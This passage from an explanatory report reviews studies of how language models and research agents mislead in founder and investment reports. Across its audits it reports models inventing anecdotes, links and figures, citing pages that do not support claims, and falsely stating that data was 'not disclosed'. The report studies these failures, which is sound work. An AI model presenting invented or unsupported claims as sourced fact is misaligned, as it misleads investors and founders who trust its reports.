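| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

*Share of answers about non-existent entities in which the model did not abstain, by type of question.*

All four models did best on questions about whether something existed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest, did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the other three types of question. The test doesn't show how the strongest current models would do, because it included no Claude model and no closed OpenAI model, and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line.

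Jung and Gonen also left out people's names, so applying the results to founders is an inference. It has some support, because how a model responded to questions about non-existent things was a fairly good guide to whether it declined to answer about rare real ones (a correlation of 0.78), though a much poorer guide for common ones (0.31). But a model may be able to tell that "entermolecule chemistry" is odd, while it has less reason to doubt a question about "Maria Keller", an ordinary name that certainly belongs to somebody.

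If the inference holds, the wording of a request matters. Someone who asks "What year did Keller finish her master's degree?" assumes that she has one. It would be safer to ask first whether any source shows that she does, and to ask for the year only if one does. Nobody has yet measured how much this helps in founder reports.

A model can decline to answer a question and still include false information in its response. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found that 11 included false information about something related. Asked about a non-existent "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known and then described a 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport, which the researchers marked as invented. In a founder report, a model might correctly write that it found no record of Keller's degree and then add a false statement about the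 university.

### A life story checked against its records

Founder reports contain connected prose, which gives a model more room to invent than a short answer does. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines an extreme case. Heather Renze, an author who was once the eighth employee of the software company Evernote, used several ChatGPT models in the summer of 2025 to draft a gift book about her life. Each of its 366 daily entries was built around a first-person anecdote. She gave the models a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records.

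A year later, AI agents based on Claude compared each anecdote with those records, which included two memoirs and a large collection of her articles and talks. They found support for 12 of the 366 anecdotes. Another 227 placed an invented scene in a real setting or among real people, 108 had no connection to the records, and 19 contradicted them. In the terms used in founder reports, 3.3% of the anecdotes were corroborated, 5.2% were refuted and 91.5% were unverifiable. Renze's headline figure of 96.7% is the share that the agents could not corroborate, and some of those anecdotes may be true.

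Some false claims recurred in different months. The models falsely stated that Renze had children, had been an ocean sailor and had played a bigger role at Evernote than she did. The most common pattern, a real setting with invented details, is also the most relevant to investors. One entry stated that she worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. Her records document the job well, but that number isn't in them. Similarly, Keller's bank might confirm that she worked there, and a reader could easily take this as evidence that she was also "head of payments" and stayed for "five years".

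The checking was not fully reliable either. The agents listed statements about Renze's education among the recurring falsehoods until she confirmed that they were true. Two further AI raters each marked a random sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original verdicts on whether an anecdote was corroborated in 95% and 98% of cases, but on the exact category in only 63% and 82%. Renze ruled on only four points, and no other person marked a sample. A language model also drafted the paper. The main result, that hardly any anecdotes had support, is convincing, but the split between the other categories is less certain.

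Renze repeated the exercise with newer models on 60 of the days. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any corroborated anecdotes from the original inputs. GPT-5.4 was then given extracts from her records and told to use only corroborated material and to admit when it didn't know. This time the raters could corroborate 10 of the 60 anecdotes, leaving 83.3% uncorroborated. A founder report would probably do better, because asking for a touching anecdote every day encourages invention. Still, supplying documents was not enough when the template required a story that the documents might not contain. A founder report with a compulsory section on "resilience" could have the same problem.

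### True facts about the wrong person

Language models invent less about things that don't exist when they can search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often declined to answer questions about made-up terms, probably because the search found nothing. But a search for a founder's name usually finds something, and the model then has to work out whether the results are about the right person.

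Besides attributing another woman's career to Keller, a model can fail to recognise her under another name. If Keller published under her maiden name, the model may miss her papers, and a true claim in her deck will look unsupported. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, looked for both problems in five older, small models by measuring whether the models' internal representations grouped mentions of the same thing together and kept different things apart. In Llama 2, representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed up in the first layer but clearly separate by the eighth, after the model had combined the name with the words around it. The models did well overall, but less well when one thing had several very different names. Two Maria Kellers who both work in finance would be harder to tell apart than the two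 Georgias, because the surrounding words would be similar.

Each time a research agent finds a new page about Keller, it has to decide whether the page describes the same person as the pages it has already collected. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested whether the size of the collection affects this decision. They used records of French companies that had won public contracts, because each company has an official number that settles whether two records match. The models saw only names and locations. For each of 266 companies, Han and colleagues showed a model between one and sixteen verified records, then a new record, and asked whether it belonged to the same company. Some of the new records did, while others came from different companies with similar names.

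As the collection grew from one record to sixteen, the models accepted more of the wrong records. The rate of false matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models. In a smaller test with 100 companies, it rose from 0.5% to 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to 22% for Claude Haiku 5.5. These rates are for companies chosen for their similar names, so they would be lower for a random pair.

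The models also accepted more of the right records. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 11% of them when it had one record to compare with, and 71% when it had sixteen. To find out whether the models had become better at telling companies apart or were just accepting matches more readily, Han and colleagues calculated how often a model rates a true match above a false one. Guessing would give 50%. For the six open models, this figure was 70% to 72% with one record and 75% to 80% with sixteen. The models had become slightly better at telling companies apart, but most of the change came from a lower standard for accepting a match.

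Han and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity. Each added record brings new features that a stranger might share, such as a city or a word in the name, while the stranger's distinguishing features stay the same. A model that gives more weight to shared features than to distinguishing ones will therefore produce more false matches as records are added. Prompt length was not the cause, because when the researchers showed the same record sixteen times, false matches became rarer in five of the six open models.

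One mistake also made others more likely. Han and colleagues took a collection of four correct records, replaced one with a record from another company, and offered the model a second record from that company. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the open models, accepted 31% of these second records when the collection was clean and 55% after the replacement. For Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, the rate rose from 13% to 25%. If a model wrongly adds a banker's conference profile to Keller's file, it becomes more likely to add the banker's board seat and degree too. The resulting career will look consistent because most of it happened to one person.

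False matches did not increase as the collection grew in Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single entry with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. This drift appeared when each record was weak evidence by itself. Han and colleagues studied only companies, but pages about a founder with a common name are also often weak evidence, giving a name, a city and a job title.

Telling the models to look for signs of a different company did not solve the problem, and it increased false matches in two of them. Requiring a higher probability before accepting a match worked. The researchers set the cut-off using records whose matches they already knew. Someone using an ordinary chat product can't set such a cut-off, but an investor can ask the model which single page connects each new fact to the founder, and then judge that page alone.

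### Finding people who fit a description

Some investors also use these tools to look for founders they haven't met. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tests this kind of search with 119 requests, such as finding senior machine-learning engineers at Google in the San Francisco area. It splits each request into separate conditions, and a model searches the web to check whether each person a platform returns satisfies them. In a sample of 200 results, the model and human reviewers agreed on 86.5% of the individual conditions.

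The company behind Lessie, one of the four platforms in the test, built the benchmark with researchers at McGill University and the University of Manitoba. Lessie came first with 65.2 points out of 100, ahead of Exa with 55.0, Claude Code with 46.0 and Juicebox with 45.8. The stated test dates, in January 2025, can't be right, because the test used models released later. The company has published its requests and prompts so others can repeat the test, but the ranking deserves little weight until someone does.

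False positives, meaning people who did not fit the request, ranged from 8.2% for Lessie to 24.6% for Juicebox. When the request was for senior product managers at financial technology startups in Singapore, Juicebox returned a product manager at a traditional bank, who matched the words "product manager", "Singapore" and "finance" but not the type of company. Even well-known founders caused difficulty. One platform correctly named Dario and Daniela Amodei as co-founders of Anthropic, but the web search returned conflicting information about the others.

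The scoring also has a flaw that matters for little-known founders. *PeopleSearchBench* gives a person zero on a condition if the search finds no evidence that they meet it, so an unverifiable claim is treated as a failed one. The paper acknowledges that this may count against people with little written about them online. An investor who ranked founders this way would favour those who are already well known.

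## Audits of long reports: do the sources hold, and how many reports contain an error?

A founder report from a research agent may include dozens of links. An investor relying on it has to check that each cited page exists, that the page supports the sentence citing it, and that the report left out nothing important. Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence that the report will pass the others. A link to Keller's old bank may work but lead to a page that doesn't mention her, and a report with perfect citations may omit that her last company went bankrupt.

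In 2026, several research groups audited reports that cite sources. Most of the reports covered science, general research tasks or large public companies. The main exception is Tang and Carson's study of a venture fund.

### Whether the cited page exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether links in model-written answers opened. They checked links from ten models and agents on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, and 168,021 more links from three models' answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy. A copy showed that the page had once existed.

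Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of links failed to open and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Google's research agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%. It also cited the most pages, an average of 113 per task, so a long list of references did not indicate careful sourcing. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links failed to open but only 3.5% were invented, because most of the dead links were to pages that had once existed. Among the 32 fields, business had the lowest share of failed links, at 5.4%, and theology the highest, at 11.4%.

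Rao and colleagues regard their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they did not count links to sites that blocked their software. But the archive is incomplete, and they count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. That mistake is probably more common with a two-year-old startup's website than with a newspaper's.

The researchers then gave three models a tool, urlhealth, which tests links in the same way, and let them correct their own citations. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final shares may be slightly too low, since a separate breakdown still lists 1.8% of the links GPT-5.1 proposed as likely inventions. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors,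 but most of those sampled worked in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, improved much less because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

Dead links are easy to remove. But a model that has to replace a dead link can do so with any page that opens, and that page may not support the sentence that cites it.

### Whether the page supports the sentence

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC, 2026) tested 14 models by having them research 130 questions and write answers with citations. Software matched each citation to its sentence and fetched the cited page. A language model then checked whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts.

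| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

*Results for five of the 14 models.*

GPT-5.4's links all opened and nearly all led to relevant pages, but more than half the pages did not support the facts they were cited for. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages will therefore trust the report too easily.

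When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the model's claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 uses. The links still opened and stayed on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have many pages to combine, but did not test this explanation. An investor who selects the most thorough research setting may therefore get a report in which a smaller share of the citations support the claims.

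The PwC test's strict rules lower the scores. A citation failed if the cited page lacked the fact or if the judge's verdict was uncertain, so an "unsupported" fact could still be true. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

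*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a similar gap in biomedical research, based on an audit of 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. (A second judging model put the last figure at 10.6%.) Partial support is easy to mistake for full support, for example when a page confirms Keller's employer but not her title.

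### Where a faulty citation enters the report

Research agents often divide the work among several models. Some search and summarise pages, others write notes from the summaries, and a coordinating model, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

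They started with a faulty sentence in the final report and compared it with all the material given to the component that wrote it. If nothing in that material fully supported the sentence, the component had invented something. If something did, they checked whether the supporting material had citations and whether the component had passed on all, some or none of them. If the component had made no error, they repeated the test on the component that supplied the material, and continued back until they found where the error began.

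Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. It was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The share of errors in the final report that began with the orchestrator was 84.7% for AI-Q, 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit.

The errors behind low recall differed between systems. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's final errors were inventions, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations, so a patient reader might still find the evidence. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% were inventions. Its orchestrator repeatedly cited sources for precise statistics they did not contain. In a founder report, the same error would appear as an invented detail with a link beside it.

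Components that summarised one page at a time were the most reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled outputs. When AI-Q's searcher combined all the pages from a query into one summary, it made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two small changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of another model's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%, with no real change in writing quality. The standard errors were about four points, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. The tracing method also makes errors, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

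### Errors along the whole research path

A research agent can also go wrong before it writes anything, by searching for the wrong thing or ignoring what it finds. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined plans, searches and interim notes as well as final reports. They tested the research agents of Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce on 100 questions. They chose 75 of these because two other agents had made many errors on them, and made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail in solvable questions. Because the questions were selected to be difficult, the results don't describe typical cases.

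The agents had retrieved nothing to support 10% to 15% of their claims. For another 7% to 21%, they had found supporting evidence but cited the wrong page. They also overlooked some of the conditions in the question, from 4% of conditions for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. Under 2% of planned steps built on an earlier false claim. When one error did lead to another, more than 57% of the original errors by Google's and OpenAI's agents came in the first third of the work.

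The agents also gave too much weight to what they found first, using fewer passages from later searches even when those searches returned more relevant pages. They also favoured information that many passages repeated. Zhan and colleagues grouped passages with similar content and found that, among the highly relevant groups, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. This could matter a great deal in founder research, where ten articles may repeat one press release and a single court record may contradict it.

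The unanswerable questions tested whether agents could recognise that there was nothing to find. Google's agent answered all 25 as if they had answers. Salesforce's correctly rejected 80% of them but got none of the 25 answerable questions right. OpenAI's scored 28% on both kinds. An agent's report that it found no record of Keller's degree is useful evidence only if the agent usually finds records that exist.

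### Whether the report left something out

Citation checks cannot reveal an omission, because there is no sentence to check. An auditor needs a separate list of what the report should contain.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built such lists from Wikipedia. They followed links from one article to related ones, turned the connections into 44,102 checkable items and wrote 144 research tasks around them. The agents saw only the tasks. The overall score combines breadth (how many of the main directions a report covers) and depth (how far it follows each). Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0%.

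The best agent did not necessarily miss 43% of everything important, because partly covered items counted as missing and a good report need not follow Wikipedia's links. The list of items came from Wikipedia, and nobody has a comparable list for Maria Keller. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a research framework limited to a copy of Wikipedia. The frameworks also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that part of the score depends on reading Wikipedia itself.

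Readers often miss omissions when they check a report unaided. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found half of the omissions. At the fund studied by Tang and Carson, reviewers who checked 240 cited claims found nine material issues that the startup reports had not mentioned. An investor can make omissions easier to see by giving the model a fixed list of questions and letting it leave answers blank.

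### 1,440 memos and 77,272 claims

The audits so far mostly count faulty claims or citations. An investor reading a whole report also wants to know how likely it is to contain at least one false statement. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*.

The team, from Columbia and New York University, chose 30 well-known public companies, such as Apple and Boeing, and 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each of the 360 combinations, they assembled the official documents: the quarterly or annual filing, the earnings release and, where available, presentations and transcripts. Four systems then wrote a memo from each set: Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. The team instructed them to write 900 to 1,200 words, use no outside knowledge, and state that a figure was not disclosed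 if the documents did not give it.

Software split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the documents from which the model had worked. Before using a passage as evidence, it checked that the company, period, measure, accounting basis and unit matched. It then gave the claim one of five labels:

- Verified: matching evidence supports the claim.
- Partially verified: the evidence supports the central statement but not every figure or detail.
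- Unverified: the claim is factual, but the documents do not settle it.
- Not applicable: the statement is a judgement or a disclaimer, such as calling the outlook "constructive".
- Refuted: matching evidence directly contradicts a material part of the claim.

| System | Verified | Partially verified | Unverified | Not applicable | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 47.37% | 26.56% | 5.19% | 19.11% | 1.77% |
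| Claude | 37.27% | 42.48% | 10.57% | 8.40% | 1.28% |
| DeepSeek | 45.79% | 35.46% | 7.92% | 9.67% | 1.17% |
| Qwen | 44.04% | 37.44% | 6.71% | 10.62% | 1.19% |

For every system, fewer than 2% of claims were refuted. This does not mean that 98% were accurate, because the software fully verified fewer than half of the claims. Between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. The count includes trivial slips as well as badly wrong profit figures, so it measures how many memos need correction, not how many would mislead an investor.

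### From errors per claim to errors per report

If each of a memo's n claims has the same probability p of being refuted, and errors occur independently, the chance that the memo contains at least one refuted claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a probability p of being wrong, a memo with n claims has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing no errors. Codex had an error rate of 1.77% per claim and averaged 63.2 claims per memo. If its errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would contain at least one (1 − 0.9823^63.2 ≈ 0.68). The actual share was 36.94%.

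| System | Claims per memo | Affected memos if errors were independent | Affected memos observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 68% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 47% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 43% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 47% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

*The column for independent errors is the writer's own arithmetic, based on the study's counts. Luo and colleagues give the formula but do not use it for prediction.*

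Errors therefore cluster, strongly in Codex's memos and slightly in the others. Differences in length do not explain the gap for Codex. If its errors were independent, about 55% of its memos would contain at least one even if each memo had only 45 claims, the fewest in any of them. Because of clustering, Codex had more error-free memos than the other systems, but it also had 25 memos with six or more refuted claims, while no other system had more than one.

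Codex's memo on Home Depot contains seven refuted claims out of 47, but they come from only four mistakes. Codex wrote three times that growth in comparable sales was not disclosed, and twice gave the same wrong figure for sales per square foot. A model writing a founder report could similarly repeat a false job title in the biography, the list of strengths and the reasons for the score, so that one mistake produces several false claims.

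By the same formula, which assumes that errors are independent, 95% of 50-claim reports would be free of refuted claims only if about one claim in a thousand were refuted. The systems in the study had more than ten times that rate.

### What the false claims looked like

Wrong numbers were the most common problem, making up 61% of Codex's refuted claims and 75% to 88% of the other systems'. Most of the other refuted claims were miscalculated growth rates, except in Codex's memos. Codex falsely stated 132 times that the company had not disclosed a figure, compared with twice for Qwen and never for Claude or DeepSeek. The earnings release given to the model for the Home Depot memo reported that comparable sales had risen by 0.8%.

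These 132 statements make up a third of Codex's refuted claims. Without them, its refuted share would be 1.19%, the same as Qwen's. The instructions rightly told the models not to guess, but a model that writes "not disclosed" instead is still making a factual claim about the documents. An investor who reads that Keller has not disclosed her previous company's accounts may think she is hiding something, when the model overlooked the page. It is safer for the model to write that it did not find the accounts and to list where it looked.

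An investment practitioner also read individual memos by three of the systems, leaving out Qwen, and identified four recurring patterns:

- Time: the memo describes something outside the reporting period. A founder report might present a funding round that Keller is still negotiating as complete.
- Unit: the source contains the figure, but the memo gets its size or direction wrong, such as turning a fall into a rise.
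- Context: the model uses the right document but the wrong place in it, such as the neighbouring row of a table.
- Concept: the memo confuses two different measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. For Keller's app, the equivalent would be downloads and monthly active users.

The software often missed chronological errors. If a memo treats an event from after the quarter as established fact, the quarter's documents may contain nothing that contradicts it, so the claim is left unverified. The practitioner's reading illustrates how memos fail but does not measure how often each kind of failure occurs.

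*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about American company filings. It checked separately whether each number in an answer was copied or calculated correctly and whether it referred to the right thing. In 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any check, the number was copied or calculated correctly but referred to the wrong thing. When asked how many shares in a games company the investment group Point72 held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in a filing, but it was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. An investor who searched the filing for "256" would find it and might consider the claim confirmed.

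### How far to trust the labels

The share of affected memos depends on the "refuted" labels, so Luo and colleagues had people review 200 of them, 50 from each system. The reviewers confirmed 188, or 94%. If 6% of all "refuted" labels were wrong and the errors were spread at random, correcting them would lower the share of affected memos by less than three percentage points.

The posted version of the paper does not show how often the software labelled a false claim as verified. The researchers sampled 500 claims labelled verified and closely reviewed 142 of them, but the paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be.

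The Home Depot memo is some reason to doubt the other labels. Its section on the latest quarter lists building-materials sales of $52.8 billion, although the memo gives total company sales for that quarter as $39.7 billion. The larger figure is presumably for the full year. The software labelled the claim partially verified, so this plain error does not count towards the refuted total. The researchers also saw cases in which the software mislabelled a correct claim after comparing a quarterly figure with evidence for a full year.

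Automated checkers can also make models look much worse than they are. After Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in their scoring software, the share of Claude's claims scored as referring to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. Modest labelling errors could erase the four-point gap between the best and worst systems, but the conclusion that over a third of memos contain a refuted claim can withstand them.

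### From public companies to founders

The models writing the memos had better source material than is usually available for a founder report. Large public companies publish detailed accounts with defined measures and reporting periods. The models were given the right documents in advance, so they did not have to search the web or work out which of several people with the same name a page described. A young startup has little more than a deck, a website and perhaps a short register entry.

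With so little evidence, more claims would probably be unverifiable than refuted. In Renze's audit of her machine-written memoir, unverifiable anecdotes far outnumbered refuted ones.

A report can have few refuted claims simply because few of its claims could be checked. Suppose a report on a founder makes 50 claims, each with a 1.2% chance of being false, independently of the others. If records exist for all 50, a checker will find at least one false claim in about 45% of such reports. If records exist for only ten, the figure drops to about 11%, even though the reports are no more accurate. An investor comparing two reports should therefore find out how many claims in each could be checked before comparing how many were found false.

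## Prediction experiments: what a founder score is worth

The report doesn't specify which outcome Maria Keller's score of 8.7 out of 10 is meant to predict. Her company might survive for five years, raise another round of funding or sell for half a billion dollars, and the sale is far less likely than survival. Once someone has chosen an outcome, an investor needs to know its base rate and how many of the earlier founders who scored close to 8.7 achieved it. If 4% did and the base rate is 2%, a founder with this score is twice as likely to succeed as the average founder but will still probably fail. That is useful to know, but a reader who sees "8.7 out of 10" could easily think the chance of success is closer to 87%.

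A score can also be useful without being a probability. If founders with high scores succeed more often than founders with low ones, an investor can use the scores to decide whom to meet first.

### Picking winners from anonymous careers

In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can pick successful founders from their careers alone. They collected 9,000 profiles, mostly of people who founded American companies between 2010 and 2018, and removed names, employers, places and dates. Each profile still gave the startup's industry, the founder's degrees with the world ranking of each university, the length of each job, the size of each employer, and any earlier company the founder had sold or taken public. All of this information predated the startup.

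A founder counted as successful if their company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million, and 810 founders (9%) met this standard. A company counted as a failure if it started with $100,000 to $4 million and had no sale, stock-market listing or substantial new funding within eight years. As worded, neither definition covers a company sold for $100 million. If the benchmark leaves such companies out, its task is easier than an investor's.

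Chen and colleagues rank models by a measure called F0.5. It combines precision with recall, which is the share of all successful founders that a method finds:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The measure gives precision twice the weight of recall, on the grounds that backing a failure costs an investor more than missing a success.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
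|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% |

*Results for six of the nine models, ordered by precision.*

The models differed mainly in how readily they predicted success. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, at 59%, but that figure is uncertain because the detailed results imply that it picked only about 42 of the 9,000 founders, 24 of them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more than two-thirds of the successful founders by picking about half of all the founders.

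Investors' precision is much lower by the same definition of success. Someone who invested in every new startup would have a precision of 1.9%, the market's base rate. The startup accelerator Y Combinator reaches 3.2%, and leading venture firms reach 5.6%, or 2.9 times the base rate. GPT-4o's precision was 3.2 times the benchmark's base rate, and Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform leading investors. They also caution that investors choose among the companies that come to them and have to compete for the good ones, whereas a model can pick any profile in the file.

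### The same method with fewer winners to find

The benchmark contains far more successes than an investor would meet. Chen and colleagues set the share at 9% to make the results more stable, and they warn against carrying the precision figures over to the real market. The effect of a lower base rate is easy to work out. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of failures that a method picks by mistake, then

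precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For GPT-4o, r is 16.2% and f works out at 3.9%. Suppose it judges 100,000 founders:

| | Base rate of 9% | Base rate of 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who succeed | 9,000 | 1,900 |
| Successes picked (16.2%) | 1,458 | 308 |
| Founders who fail | 91,000 | 98,100 |
| Failures picked (3.9%) | 3,552 | 3,829 |
| Precision | 29.1% | 7.4% |

*The writer's own arithmetic, based on the benchmark's results for GPT-4o.*

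The method is the same in both columns, but the real market has fewer successes to find and slightly more failures to pick by mistake, so about 93 of every 100 picks fail. GPT-5's precision would fall from 53.7% to about 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.6% to under 3%.

GPT-4o's 7.4% is still higher than the leading firms' 5.6%. This lead holds only if the model would wrongly pick the same share of failed founders in the real market, where those founders may look different from the ones in the benchmark.

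A sample with even more successes can make a method look much more accurate than it would be in practice. In *SSFF*, Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024) had GPT-4 sort about 2,000 founders into five levels of experience. At the top level, 92% of founders had succeeded, compared with half of the whole sample. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same sorting would give top-level founders a success rate of about 18%. This estimate is rough because only eight founders at the top level had failed.

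### What a career history leaves out

A CV may not contain enough information for much better predictions. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, April 2026) tested how well the VCBench profiles can predict founders' success. Ihlamur turned each profile into 28 measures, such as the size of past employers, and trained conventional statistical models on them in more than 120 experiments. On 4,500 profiles that the benchmark's organisers had kept private, the final model predicted that 224 founders would succeed. Of these, 73 had succeeded, a precision of about 33%. The model missed the other 332 successful founders.

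Much of the useful information came from whether the founder had an earlier exit, meaning a company sold or taken public. In the training data, 8.5% of founders without an exit succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those with one and 60% of those with two. On a validation set of 900 profiles, a rule that picked everyone with an exit had an F0.5 of 28.9%, almost as good as the full model's 30.3%. But 68 of the 81 successful founders in that set had no earlier exit, and their profiles looked like those of founders who failed. If Keller has never had an exit, a model can predict little from her CV.

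Among the founders the model predicted would succeed, those who failed had, on average, more prestigious degrees than those who succeeded.

Ihlamur also had Claude Haiku, a small language model, read a written version of each profile and extract nine traits, including depth of expertise and signs of conviction. These traits did not improve the predictions. The benchmark's software had generated the written profiles from the same records, so the model was only rephrasing the CV. Similarly, when a founder report calls Keller "exceptionally strong" because of a degree and one job, the phrase adds no information beyond those two facts. Ihlamur acknowledges that a biography or deck written by a person might contain new information.

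Ihlamur considers these results close to the limit of what the data can predict, but two methods built on language models had already scored higher on the benchmark's leaderboard. One scored 34.0% by having a model write an investment policy from examples with known outcomes and revise it after each mistake. The other scored 36.6% by training a model with rewards for correct predictions. The nine off-the-shelf models that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 11.8% and 25.1%. Learning from known outcomes therefore seems to help, but an investor who types a request into a chat window gets a model that hasn't been prepared this way.

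### High scores from thin material

Older models often predicted success for almost everyone. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of under 100 words and some information about the founders for each of 50 startups, ten of which had succeeded. It predicted success for 47, including all ten that had succeeded. They suspect that it relied too much on the founders' claims, but they did not test this. The best version of their own system, which divides the analysis among several models and adds conventional statistics, predicted 25 of the 50 outcomes correctly, while predicting failure for every startup would have been correct for 40.

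One of the prompts in that system shows the model how to write a verdict, with sample ratings such as "Founder Competency: 9.1/10". The sample gives reasons for the rating but no success rate for founders rated 9.1. A model that imitates it can produce a score to one decimal place with no basis for that precision.

This optimism can vary between tests of the same model. GPT-4o predicted success for 94% of the startups in that test but for only about 5% of the founders in VCBench. The two tests used different prompts and material, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. But a score of 8.7 from one prompt may not mean the same as an 8.7 from another.

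Stating the base rate in the prompt may keep forecasts realistic. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) studied 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Within 18 months, 0.78% of the launches led to a Series A, usually a startup's first large round from venture funds. The study gave three Gemini models this rate and 11 facts about each launch, such as votes and team size. The models' average forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 1.3%, close to the actual rate, but the study did not test the same prompt without the rate.

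A model whose average prediction is realistic can still produce a poor ranking. On a measure where a random order scores 0.008, the best Gemini model scored 0.034 and a simple statistical model trained on past launches scored 0.044, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three Gemini models, scored 0.023.

Models may also favour founders who have been written about more. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), nine models were shown 36 statements about two companies, 24 about one and 12 about the other, and asked to invest in one. Two-thirds of the statements about each company were positive. On average, the models chose the less-described company 31% of the time, compared with 40% for a group of 100 people. GPT-5 chose it 9% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.2 chose it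 43%, which is not clearly different from an even split.

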